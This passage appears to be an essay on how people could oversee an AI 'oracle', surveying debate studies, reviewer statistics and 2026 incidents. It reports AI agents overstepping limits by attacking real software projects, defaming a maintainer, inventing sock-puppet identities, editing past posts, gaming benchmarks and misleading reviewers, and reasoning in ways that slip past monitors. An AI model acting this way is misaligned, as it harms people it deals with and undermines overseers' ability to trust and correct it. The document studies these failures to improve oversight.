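Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that a judge would probably like best. This made the AI judge more accurate when there were two debaters, because the side with the right answer gained more from it, but less accurate when there was a single adviser. A laboratory with one oracle has a single adviser, which is a good reason to want an opponent for the oracle.

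However, the judges mainly lacked access to the story, and the debaters could provide the relevant parts in quotations that nobody had to take on trust. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that most of the positive findings on debate come from experiments like this one, which keep reference material from the judge. Operators usually have the oracle's whole document but lack the ability to tell whether it is right, and a debater can't give them that ability by quoting a passage.

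### When the judge can see everything

Results are more mixed when the judge has the same material as the debaters. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, a critic of the same kind agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models and made no real difference in the other two.

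In the three successful pairings, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. An oracle's operators would want this improvement because false acceptance is their main worry. Elasky and colleagues found that for debate to help, the critic had to be better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge had to check the critic's claims. In the two pairings where debate failed, judges did much less checking once a critic appeared and treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself. With only five pairings, this explanation is little more than a reasonable hypothesis. Later rounds of argument added nothing measurable, so a laboratory could get most of the benefit from one independent critique.

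*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent experiment with human judges, with 507 participants across several arrangements. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, such as "mirror life". Among those who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, the share of correct answers rose from 41% before the debate to 58% after it. Among those who questioned a single AI adviser instead, the share went from 51% to 49%.

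The rise is statistically significant, but the judges only went from worse than a coin toss to a little better than one. Confident judges were somewhat more accurate. Among people who read debates alone or in groups, 61% answered correctly afterwards, compared with 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. A laboratory that acted only on confident verdicts would still be wrong a quarter of the time, even on questions that take only a paragraph to explain.

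### Debaters who win for the wrong reasons

Debaters can still manipulate the judge who reads their debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI debaters accuse different suspects in four detective stories with known culprits. They then rewrote one side's speeches to include a rhetorical trick: repeated early framing, extra length, technical jargon or a logical fallacy. Neither side could invent evidence. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit.

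The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was accusing the right suspect. If the honest side would normally win 60% of debates, a shift of this size would reduce that to about 51%. No single trick had a statistically significant effect, although all four estimates were in the same direction. Liu and colleagues kept only the rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so a randomly chosen trick would probably have a smaller effect. However, training on a judge's verdicts would select for tricks that sway the judge in a similar way, and more strongly.

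*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested such training at Google DeepMind. One model learned both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, and a weaker, fixed model judged which side was right. Without a critic, the solver learned to persuade the judge to accept wrong answers, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and then stayed high for much longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%.

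The lasting accuracy matters more to a laboratory with no answer key than the two points do. But the result depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the judge favoured long text, so the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues expect training to produce this kind of exploitation by default unless developers restrict the debaters. A limit of up to 150 words fixed the problem, but it also kept the critic from explaining complicated objections properly. This is the bandwidth problem again, and here it restricts the system meant to protect the operators as well.

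Some arguments may be too long for a judge to follow, as *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* also warns. In the difficult case, known as an obfuscated argument, even the honest debater can't say exactly where the error is. Suppose the critic can tell that a 300-claim argument for a new design must be wrong, because the conclusion contradicts something it knows, but each claim looks plausible on its own. The judge asks the critic to name the false claim. If the critic can only guess, ten attempts give it about a 3% chance of finding that claim. If all ten miss, the argument's author wins by defending ten true claims in a row.

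Researchers have designed a variant called prover-estimator debate to reduce this risk. Elasky and colleagues describe it as theoretical work and didn't test it in their own experiment. Meanwhile, a laboratory can require the author to keep arguments short enough to check, and reject any that are too long even if no critic has found a mistake. The laboratory would lose some correct designs, possibly including the ones it built the oracle to find.

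Debate also depends on the two sides actually opposing each other. In the experiments by Khan, Carro and Kenton and their colleagues, both debaters were copies of the same model. Copies are likely to share blind spots, and the judge will not hear about a flaw that neither notices. If an oracle has a hidden goal, its copy may have the same one and could criticize harmless details without mentioning the flaw the oracle planted. Rewarding only one winner discourages this, but probably not in a system that puts more weight on what people build than on the reward. A critic from another developer seems safer than a copy.

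### Dividing the text among readers

A laboratory can also limit persuasion by giving each reader only part of the oracle's answer. If eight people each read five pages of a forty-page recommendation, nobody sees the complete case for the design. But each would still read about 37 of the 300 claims, as many as the AI systems made in a typical conversation in the 2026 persuasion trials. Dividing the answer into eight parts may therefore not be enough to keep readers from being persuaded by their own part.

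If each reviewer reads only one part of a proposal, they may all miss a flaw that spans two parts. Suppose two reviewers divide the earlier proposal to replace a laboratory's two monitors with Monitor C. One confirms that Monitor C catches copying over the network. The other confirms that the old monitors are unnecessary once something else catches copying. Both are right about their own pages, but neither learns that portable drives will be unmonitored.

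Giving reviewers overlapping parts helps. Suppose the laboratory divides the 40-page document into quarters and gives each of the six possible pairs of quarters to a different reader. Together they read 120 pages, as much as three people who each read the whole document. Each quarter has three readers, and any two claims have at least one reader who sees both.

If a reader who has all the relevant pages notices a flaw 30% of the time, the two arrangements compare as follows.

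| Where the flaw lies | Three readers, whole document | Six readers, two quarters each |
|---|---|---|
| Within one quarter | 66% | 66% |
| Across two quarters | 66% | 30% |
| Across three quarters | 66% | 0% |

For the same amount of reading, reviewers who divide a recommendation among themselves are just as likely to catch local mistakes, but much less likely to catch mistakes that depend on how the parts fit together. An oracle that knew where the recommendation would be divided could spread a flaw across three of the four parts. The laboratory can make this harder by choosing the dividing points at random after the oracle has finished, or by having one more person check each part's assumptions against the other parts' conclusions. That person needs only a list of the assumptions and conclusions, without the arguments for them, but whoever writes the list may miss an assumption that the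 oracle left unstated.

Letting the readers discuss their parts would also help them see the flaw, but it would expose them to the persuasive case that the division was meant to break up. Divided reading seems most useful for documents whose parts are independent, such as a set of twenty separate tests. For a theory of friendly AI, in which the proof on page 35 uses the definition on page 2, it seems to lose more than it gains. These arguments rest on arithmetic, and an experiment with planted flaws would be better evidence than all of them.

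### How much a second and third reviewer add

The 66% in the table is the chance that at least one of three reviewers catches the flaw if each independently misses it 70% of the time. All three then miss it 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34% of the time.

Having three reviewers helps only if one objection is enough to stop the design. If the laboratory rejects a design only when two of them object, it stops the flawed design 22% of the time, which is worse than relying on one reviewer. Majority voting improves on individual judgment when each reviewer is more likely to be right than wrong. Reviewers looking for a well-hidden flaw are usually more likely to miss it, and then the majority outvotes the one person who found it. In practice, that person can show the others the flaw, and the laboratory should make sure they get the chance.

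The other assumption is that reviewers catch flaws independently. Suppose half of all flaws are invisible to every reviewer, and each reviewer catches 60% of the rest. Each still catches 30% of flaws overall, so their individual records look the same as before, but three together catch only half of 1 − 0.4³, or 47%. Ten independent reviewers would catch 97%, while ten with these shared blind spots cannot exceed 50%.

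A laboratory could find out whether its reviewers are independent or share a blind spot by planting flaws and counting how often two reviewers catch the same one. Two independent reviewers would both catch 9% of the flaws (0.3 × 0.3), while two with the shared blind spot would both catch 18% (half of 0.6 × 0.6). The test covers only flaws that someone at the laboratory can think of, which may leave out the dangerous ones.

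Similar arithmetic applies to persuasion. Suppose each of five readers has an independent 10% chance of being persuaded to approve a bad design, and a 90% chance of approving a good one.

| Approvals needed | Bad design accepted | Good design accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 41% | Over 99.9% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| All five | 0.001% | 59% |

In theory, requiring all five to approve makes the laboratory extremely safe, but it also rejects four good designs in ten. It also gives the oracle a new way to interfere, because it can block a good design by turning just one reader against it. If its chance with each reader is again 10%, it succeeds 41% of the time. Blocking a good design matters less than getting a harmful one approved, but over many decisions the oracle could choose among designs by elimination.

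The 0.001% figure is not credible. Suppose that in 2% of cases the oracle finds an argument that persuades all five readers, perhaps because they trained in the same field and accept the same doubtful assumption. The risk under the unanimity rule is then at least 2%, which is 2,000 times as high. Adding a sixth and seventh reader from the same field would not reduce that 2%, so the laboratory would gain more from adding one reader who doubts the assumption.

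### How often reviewers share mistakes

Human reviewers are likely to overlap a good deal in what they find. Those in the *BMJ* trial tended to notice the same error, so a second reviewer would often find what the first had already found. The position of a flaw also affects whether reviewers catch it. Suppose they catch it 61% of the time when they read it first and 36% when they read it last, as with one bug in the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues. If two reviewers both read in the usual order and the oracle puts the flaw at the end, at least one of them catches it 59% of the time. If one of them starts from the back, which takes little extra effort, the figure is 75%.

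Groups can also follow a bad adviser. In *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence*, Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues (2021) had an honest adviser compete for influence with one that sometimes gave false advice for strategic reasons. Their game-theoretic analysis indicates that false advice benefits an adviser whom people are ignoring. The strategic adviser gained more influence than the honest one over individuals, pairs who could talk to each other, and groups that decided by majority, so neither discussion nor voting was enough to protect people from it.

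In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, groups of people did best when they voted without discussing the debate first. Votes weighted by confidence were right 46% of the time before the debate and 65% after it. In groups that talked, 63% of individuals were right before the discussion and 62% after it. The discussions lasted ten minutes at most, which might be too short for anyone to explain a difficult point. Still, the result suggests that reviewers should write down their verdicts before they meet, so that a correct minority is at least on record.

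Panels of AI reviewers did worse. Carro and colleagues prompted some AI judges with a true background belief and others with a false one, then formed panels in which one view or the other had a majority of one. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, the share of correct decisions fell from 49% to 44%. Even on panels where most judges had started with the true belief, it fell from 93% to 82%. Using seven copies instead of three did not reliably improve the results under any of the voting or discussion rules.

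The judges mostly moved towards the majority. When copies of one model discussed without having to agree, correct judges were more easily swayed than incorrect ones. In panels of three, lone judges with the true belief abandoned the right answer 26% of the time, while lone judges with the false belief adopted it 18% of the time. In panels that mixed models from different developers, these figures were 19% and 26%, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge mixed panels from 58% to 64%.

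The mixed panels also had invented demographic identities, so the benefit may not come from the choice of models alone. The researchers planted the false beliefs themselves, so the experiment shows how a panel handles a shared mistake but not how often real AI reviewers share one. Copies of the same model presumably share most of their mistakes. Seven approvals from seven runs of the same AI reviewer show that the reviewer is consistent, and a laboratory should count them as roughly one vote.

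## Pressure on open-source maintainers who review code

Open-source software is code that anyone may read, copy and offer to improve. Its maintainers decide which proposed changes to accept. Like an oracle's operators, they review technical work from authors whose motives they don't know. A laboratory can at least find out that seven approvals came from one AI model, but a volunteer maintainer often can't tell whether three comments in favour of a change come from three people. People have pressured maintainers to give way, and in 2026 AI agents apparently did too.

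### The xz Utils backdoor

xz Utils is a set of compression tools that most versions of Linux include. For many years one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, did nearly all the work on it. In 2021 an account under the name Jia Tan began sending him useful changes. In 2022 other accounts complained on the project's mailing list that changes were waiting too long, and urged him to bring in another maintainer. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that the project was a hobby. Over the following months he gave Jia Tan more responsibility, including the power to publish new versions.

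In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version with a hidden backdoor that would have let its owner run commands on other people's machines. About five weeks later Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor while investigating why remote logins on a test machine were taking half a second longer than usual. Most Linux users had not yet received the new version.

Nobody has publicly established who was behind Jia Tan, or whether the same people ran the accounts that posted complaints. Some of those accounts had almost no history elsewhere, which is suspicious, but impatient strangers are also common on mailing lists.

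By 2024 the person who wrote the malicious change was also one of the people in charge of reviewing changes, so whoever was responsible did not need to convince Collin that bad code was good. Something similar could happen in a laboratory without any plot. After two years of good answers from an oracle, overworked reviewers might start approving its recommendations without comment, much as reviewers did with AI-written code at the company that doubled its output. Freund found the backdoor, which review had missed, by measuring something that Jia Tan did not control.

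### An attack on a maintainer's reputation

In February 2026 an account called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, noted that the proposal responded to a task labelled "Good first issue", which projects use to mark tasks for newcomers. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that AI tools had brought the project a surge of poor contributions, so it required a human who could show that they understood any new code.

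The account then published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity. It used his past contributions to call him a hypocrite and presented some invented details as fact. The account apologised in a later post. The attack didn't get the code accepted, though Shambaugh thinks such an attack would work today against the right person.

These events are public, but the role of the agent's owner is much less certain. The owner came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In the statement, which Shambaugh quotes in a follow-up, the owner denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The owner admits usually telling the agent to answer comments without asking, and gives no reason for leaving it running for six days afterwards.

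Shambaugh gives a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without instruction or approval, 20% that its owner directed or approved it, and 5% that a person posed as an AI. The account was active for 59 hours without a break and produced long, researched posts faster than a person could have by hand, which supports the first explanation. But the owner could have sent the agent messages during those hours, and no outsider has seen a full log. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* refers to an "alleged AI agent" and notes that people had been posing as agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

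Even if nobody ordered the attack, it's unclear who made it more likely. The agent's personality file, as the owner published it, included the instruction "Don't stand down". The agent could edit this file, and the owner claims not to know when that line appeared. Either the owner or the agent may have written the line, and the whole file may be made up.

The case is therefore weak evidence about what AI agents do unprompted, but better evidence about the position a reviewer is in. The post attacked Shambaugh's motives, but he could stand by his decision without winning an argument about the code's speed, because the rule he had applied didn't depend on the code's quality.

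### Fake identities in a government test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had much fuller records of its own incident. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve security challenges on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

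Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These rates don't carry over to ordinary use because the filters were missing, some prompts contained an error that made the task appear impossible within the rules, and the runs were not independent, since some agents found and reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind.

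In the worst run, according to Gooding in *UK Cyber Test*, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project that it had wrongly concluded was connected to the test. It hid the code behind a legitimate bug fix, researched the maintainers, and created several false identities to press for approval. When someone challenged the change in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

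According to NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, a Reuters story, the outsider who posted a warning that the change contained malware was Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student contributing to projects to improve his chances of an internship. The agent replied with a detailed denial, and a second account, posing as a German engineer, agreed that the code was clean. Demir said the replies made him wonder whether he was wrongly accusing someone.

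That second account posed as the kind of independent reviewer a laboratory would want. Gooding reports that the agent timed the comments from its two accounts to make them seem unrelated. Three people appeared to be discussing the code, and two of them opposed Demir, so a count of opinions would have favoured the malware.

Demir instead went back to the code, ran it in an isolated environment, and asked Anthropic's Claude to help him assess it, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). It's a little surprising that an AI from the attacker's developer helped expose it, but this one had a separate task that didn't depend on the change being accepted.

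AISI concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. An incident in one of Anthropic's own tests suggests how much that vigilance mattered. Gooding notes that Mythos 5 published a malicious package directly to a public software library, with no maintainer to approve it, and the package ran on 15 real systems.

### Asking the model about its own conduct

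AISI could not initially tell how far the agent had recognised that it was dealing with real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, using the worst run. They took the agent's summary of its work from just before it submitted the malicious change and added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the situation directly.

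After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even after 16 additions, it attacked in every sample. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. Most of the other models they tested showed a similar but generally smaller gap between answers and actions.

Mythos 5 often justified its actions by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. It commonly treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers routinely use such assistants. All the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. They call this motivated reasoning, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also names as one cause of the incidents.

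The easiest way for operators to check an oracle is to question it. They might ask whether leaving out a failed trial would mislead readers, and the oracle might correctly answer that it would. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training carries over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, although they could not test this. If they are right, the oracle might still leave out the failed trial when it writes a forty-page document.

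In 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and six other models in 8% or fewer. The comparison is uncertain because GPT-6 Astra usually stated in its reasoning that the results it was receiving were fabricated, and the newer Anthropic models, which did best, more often suspected that their alignment was being tested.

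### What an oracle could do with text alone

These agents could open accounts, write to people and come back the next day. An oracle can influence people only through its answer, which rules out some kinds of pressure but leaves others almost unchanged.

| Pressure on maintainers | The nearest thing an oracle could do |
|---|---|
| Malicious code behind a real bug fix | A flaw inside a real improvement |
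| A record of useful changes | A record of useful answers |
| A second account that vouches for the change | A claim that other experts or tests support the design |
| Detailed denials of an objection | The same, if operators send it the objection |
| A public attack on a reviewer's motives | Remarks in an answer about reviewers' bias |
| Hidden instructions to reviewers' AI tools | The same, if an AI reads the original answer |
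| Edits to earlier posts | Nothing, if the laboratory keeps copies |

The laboratory has some control over several of these tactics. An oracle can't write about a reviewer's past mistakes if it doesn't know who reviews its work or how they voted. It can't support its own advice with a false second opinion unless the laboratory asks another copy of it for an opinion. The agent's hidden instructions to coding assistants are a reason to remove text that human readers can't see from an answer before an AI reviewer or rewriter reads it.

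Objections are harder to deal with. Reviewers who doubt a claim naturally ask its author, who may have a good explanation. But Demir began to doubt himself after reading the replies, even though he had found real malware. A reviewer could write down the objection and test it before putting it to the oracle. A laboratory could also have a colleague who hasn't read the oracle's reply judge whether the test settles the matter.

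### Why two of the maintainers could refuse

In both of the 2026 cases, the maintainers could refuse the code and lose little. matplotlib works well without one small speed improvement, and the other project could manage without a bug fix from a stranger. Collin, however, needed help, and turning Jia Tan away would have left him with all the work. Three cases are too few to establish that need is what makes reviewers vulnerable, but a laboratory that builds an oracle because its own researchers are stuck would be in a position more like Collin's.

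A rule like matplotlib's could make refusal easier. If a laboratory accepts no recommendation until one of its own staff can explain it without the oracle's text, a reviewer can reject a brilliant forty-page argument without having to refute it. But the laboratory will also reject some correct ideas that nobody on its staff understands yet.

Demir could also test the malware by observing what it did when it ran, which operators can't do with a theory of friendly AI. Nobody had assigned him to the project. He was there by luck, and he saw the change only because it was public. Outsiders couldn't make a similar chance discovery at a laboratory that keeps its oracle's recommendations secret.

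The record probably overstates how often reviewers catch these attempts, because it omits the ones nobody noticed. Gooding worries about what happens when agents try the same thing on many overstretched projects at once. If maintainers caught 95% of such attempts, an agent that tried 50 projects would still have about a 92% chance of getting at least one malicious change accepted (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

An oracle that advises only one laboratory has a harder time because it can't change its identity, whereas the agents could abandon an exposed account and open another. If the laboratory stops using the oracle the first time a reviewer catches a planted flaw, the oracle has a 5% chance of getting a flaw accepted, because its first attempt must succeed.

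A planted flaw is hard to tell from an honest mistake. A laboratory that shut down its oracle after every serious error would soon have none, but forgiving every error would give a dishonest oracle all 50 attempts. Reading the oracle's private reasoning might help, as it helped AISI reconstruct what its agents had done. However, Järviniemi and colleagues warn that motivated reasoning can hide misconduct from this kind of monitoring too. They write that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in the company's own incident, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified.

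## AI systems that already propose safety methods

The agents that pushed malicious code were working on security challenges, but other agents are now asked directly how to make AI safe. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 propose ways to train small language models to behave better. These agents are not oracles, since they can search the web and run code, but they produce safety recommendations that a laboratory has to decide whether to trust.

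### Ten failures and a score

Each run tried to reduce one kind of bad behaviour in one small model.

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up the truth to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in a disguised form |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain a needless advantage |
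| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

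Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, chose a method, described it in a short paper and submitted the code. If the code passed a check, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the result, and the agent used the score to choose its next attempt. The agents could see each other's methods and scores.

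The scores came from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For each benchmark, the program calculated

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is a perfect score. A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the overall score was their geometric mean, which punishes a method for neglecting any of them. If a method closes 64% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third, the ordinary average is 43%, but the geometric mean is only 16%.

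Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. They tested the leading methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen, on larger models, and with Petri, a tool in which one AI model holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour in another. According to Anthropic, the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark.

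One early test came closer to the original hope that an AI could help people build a safer and more powerful AI. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Within about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The unfinished model had already received some safety training.

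### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and each researcher had up to eight hours per idea. On all seven, the agents found a method that scored higher than the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero.

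Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results and couldn't revise them. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so it partly reflects luck. If all 150 were equally good and random error typically shifted a score by 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high.

The size of the agents' advantage also depends on which human figure is used for comparison. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, and the six human proposals closed an average of 20%. But the agents' best method performed only 20% better than the best human proposal. The central idea of both was to train the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it.

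Thirty runs in which the agents started from a human idea performed about as well as 30 in which they chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose the benchmarks and refine the methods the agents find. An hour of an agent's work cost about $4, compared with $150 for a researcher's.

### What people read, and what the agents tried to hide

The agents could try a method without human approval. One AI monitor read the code to check that the method didn't use benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model. Another compared the code with the agent's paper and rejected the method if the two differed in any important way. People checked the benchmarks by reading about 25 questions and 25 answers from each.

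The rules for the papers removed several choices that can make a technical document misleading. An agent had to write its paper before it saw any results and couldn't change it afterwards. The paper had to describe the method neutrally, without claiming that the method worked, and list the details needed to repeat the training.

Some agents still cheated. An AI monitor read the records of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' reasoning, and another check confirmed cheating in 39 (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, an agent wrote training data that imitated a benchmark. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. Some cases fell into more than one group. One agent reasoned that if it varied the wording enough, it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern".

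The lucky resubmissions were the only cheating that gained anything, and none of the cheating produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning. Anthropic also says Claude has cheated by extracting test answers from a remote system and by selecting favourable results.

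### Two papers that people had to judge

Most research doesn't produce a score that settles whether it is good. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other concerned how to detect that new data differ from the data a model was built for. Neither required a complete safety method, but both required an agent to choose its own experiments and argue for a conclusion.

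The agents again ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors reviewed the results and rejected both papers, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

The reviewers mainly complained that the evidence didn't support the conclusions. One agent tested a few signals that might reveal a change in the data, found they failed, and concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". David Africa thought the personas agent had hand-picked the traits it studied and that one of its measures might be circular. Both reviewers found the writing hard to follow.

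The agents could also get reviews from AI systems. These reviews raised many of the same problems and differed mostly in emphasis. The AI reviews would list a fatal weakness in the choice of data among many minor complaints, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have redesigned the experiments. They also relied too heavily on one lenient AI reviewer that had recommended accepting early drafts.

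Good human review took a lot of time. The reviewers had spent months on the same questions before they saw the agents' papers, and Kirgis and colleagues say they could study only two papers because grading of this depth takes experts days. At two days per method, one person would need nearly 15 years to review the 1,601 methods in the other study.

The rejections are some evidence that experts can recognise bad research, but these papers were not hard to reject. The agents hadn't tried to disguise their failures. They dropped more marketable claims when the experiments didn't support them, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to game the review. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Experts who rejected these two papers might still accept a polished one with a hidden flaw.

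The results may also apply less to newer systems. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol repeated most of the failures, but Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model. They acknowledge that some members of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit.

### Advice with a score and advice with an argument

When an agent proposes a method for reducing sycophancy, the scoring program loads the trained model and counts its answers. It doesn't use the agent's explanation, so a persuasive one can help the method get past the reviewer but can't raise its score from 20% to 60%. A paper about personas lacks this protection, because its readers have to judge from the text and the experiments whether the conclusion follows.

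Scoring the methods still leaves an agent some freedom in which one it recommends. Suppose the top 16 of the 150 methods have scores too close to tell apart. An agent that recommends one of them has four bits of choice, and one of the 16 might have a side effect that no benchmark measures. A score therefore protects better against persuasive wording than against a flawed design.

Benchmark testing also protects only if the benchmark represents the danger. In one test, Chen and colleagues scored the agents on a single benchmark for prompt injection. The best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, which alone would have suggested that the problem was mostly solved. But it closed only 2.0% on a second benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where the trained model did worse than the untrained one.

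The agents could also raise a safety score by making the model less useful, because a model that refuses every request never helps with a harmful one. On one jailbreak benchmark, methods that made models refuse too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for methods that passed a check for excessive refusal. In the most extreme case, a model complied with only 6% of harmless requests. In a week-long run on a larger model, the highest-scoring method reached 48.0 but failed the same check, and the best method that passed it reached 21.6.

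Chen and colleagues had expected this trick and installed the check in advance, but other harmful side effects got through. All ten of the reported methods made the model worse at following detailed instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the failures. The test of general abilities was too small to rule out chance as the cause of these drops, and could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an earlier version of the paper by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, stated that the methods preserved general capability. The revised version says "largely preserves" and drops "Reliably" from the title.

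Rare failures are even easier to miss, because the benchmarks averaged only about 200 test questions. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures among the main problems with their approach, because the agents can only improve a score that someone has defined.

One remedy they suggest is to have an AI system turn a few examples of a new failure into a test. This would save researchers a lot of work, but it would also give the system some control over what the score measures. If the same system also proposed the training method, it would be writing the test for its own proposal. Much of the current protection depends on people choosing the benchmarks.

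### Whether to delegate alignment research

The case for delegating safety research to AI systems is mainly about speed. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith worries that AI systems will rapidly improve AI while safety research still depends on a small number of slow human researchers. He wants to build AI systems that can do alignment research safely and match the best human researchers. People could still check the work, and he thinks there is "a real shot" at success.

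Carlsmith divides research by how people judge it. In what he calls "number-go-up" research, they ask whether a measurement improved. In normal science, they ask whether the experiments were sound and the hypothesis fits the results. In conceptual research, they have no decisive experiment or proof, so they have to reason about it, as philosophers do. He is fairly optimistic about automating alignment research that people can test by experiment or check formally. He would then use the automated researchers to improve how people judge the rest.

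On this scale, the work on the ten failures was mostly number-go-up research, and the two rejected papers were closer to normal science. Much of a theory of friendly AI would be conceptual. The 2026 results show strong performance on the kind of research that is easiest to judge and failure on the next easiest. But they also partly support Carlsmith, because the reviewers easily recognised the failure.

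Carlsmith also distinguishes between judging research and judging the system that wrote it. A laboratory that can't check an AI's conceptual work could study how the AI behaves on work it can check, and infer how far to trust the rest. That inference fails if the AI behaves well only where people could catch it misbehaving. Carlsmith accepts that such an AI might sabotage its research, withhold good ideas or manipulate people. He thinks it is possible to get useful safety research from it anyway, but he calls this "quite scary" and expects laboratories would need strong ways of checking the research itself.

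Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that the plan could fail even if no AI has a hidden goal. Before a laboratory deploys a new AI, it must judge how likely the AI is to have such a goal. It can't safely test this by putting a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm, so it has to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and decide how much that evidence shows. People make systematic mistakes in such decisions, so an AI trained on their judgements will learn to make mistakes that they don't notice.

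Bowkis and colleagues expect these mistakes to be harder to find than human ones. Training AI systems for approval leaves the errors that reviewers miss, as the experiments with reading and programming answers suggested. They may also make mistakes that no human colleague would. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", letting the model under test see what the researchers are looking for. A reviewer who checked the reasoning and statistics might never look at the file name.

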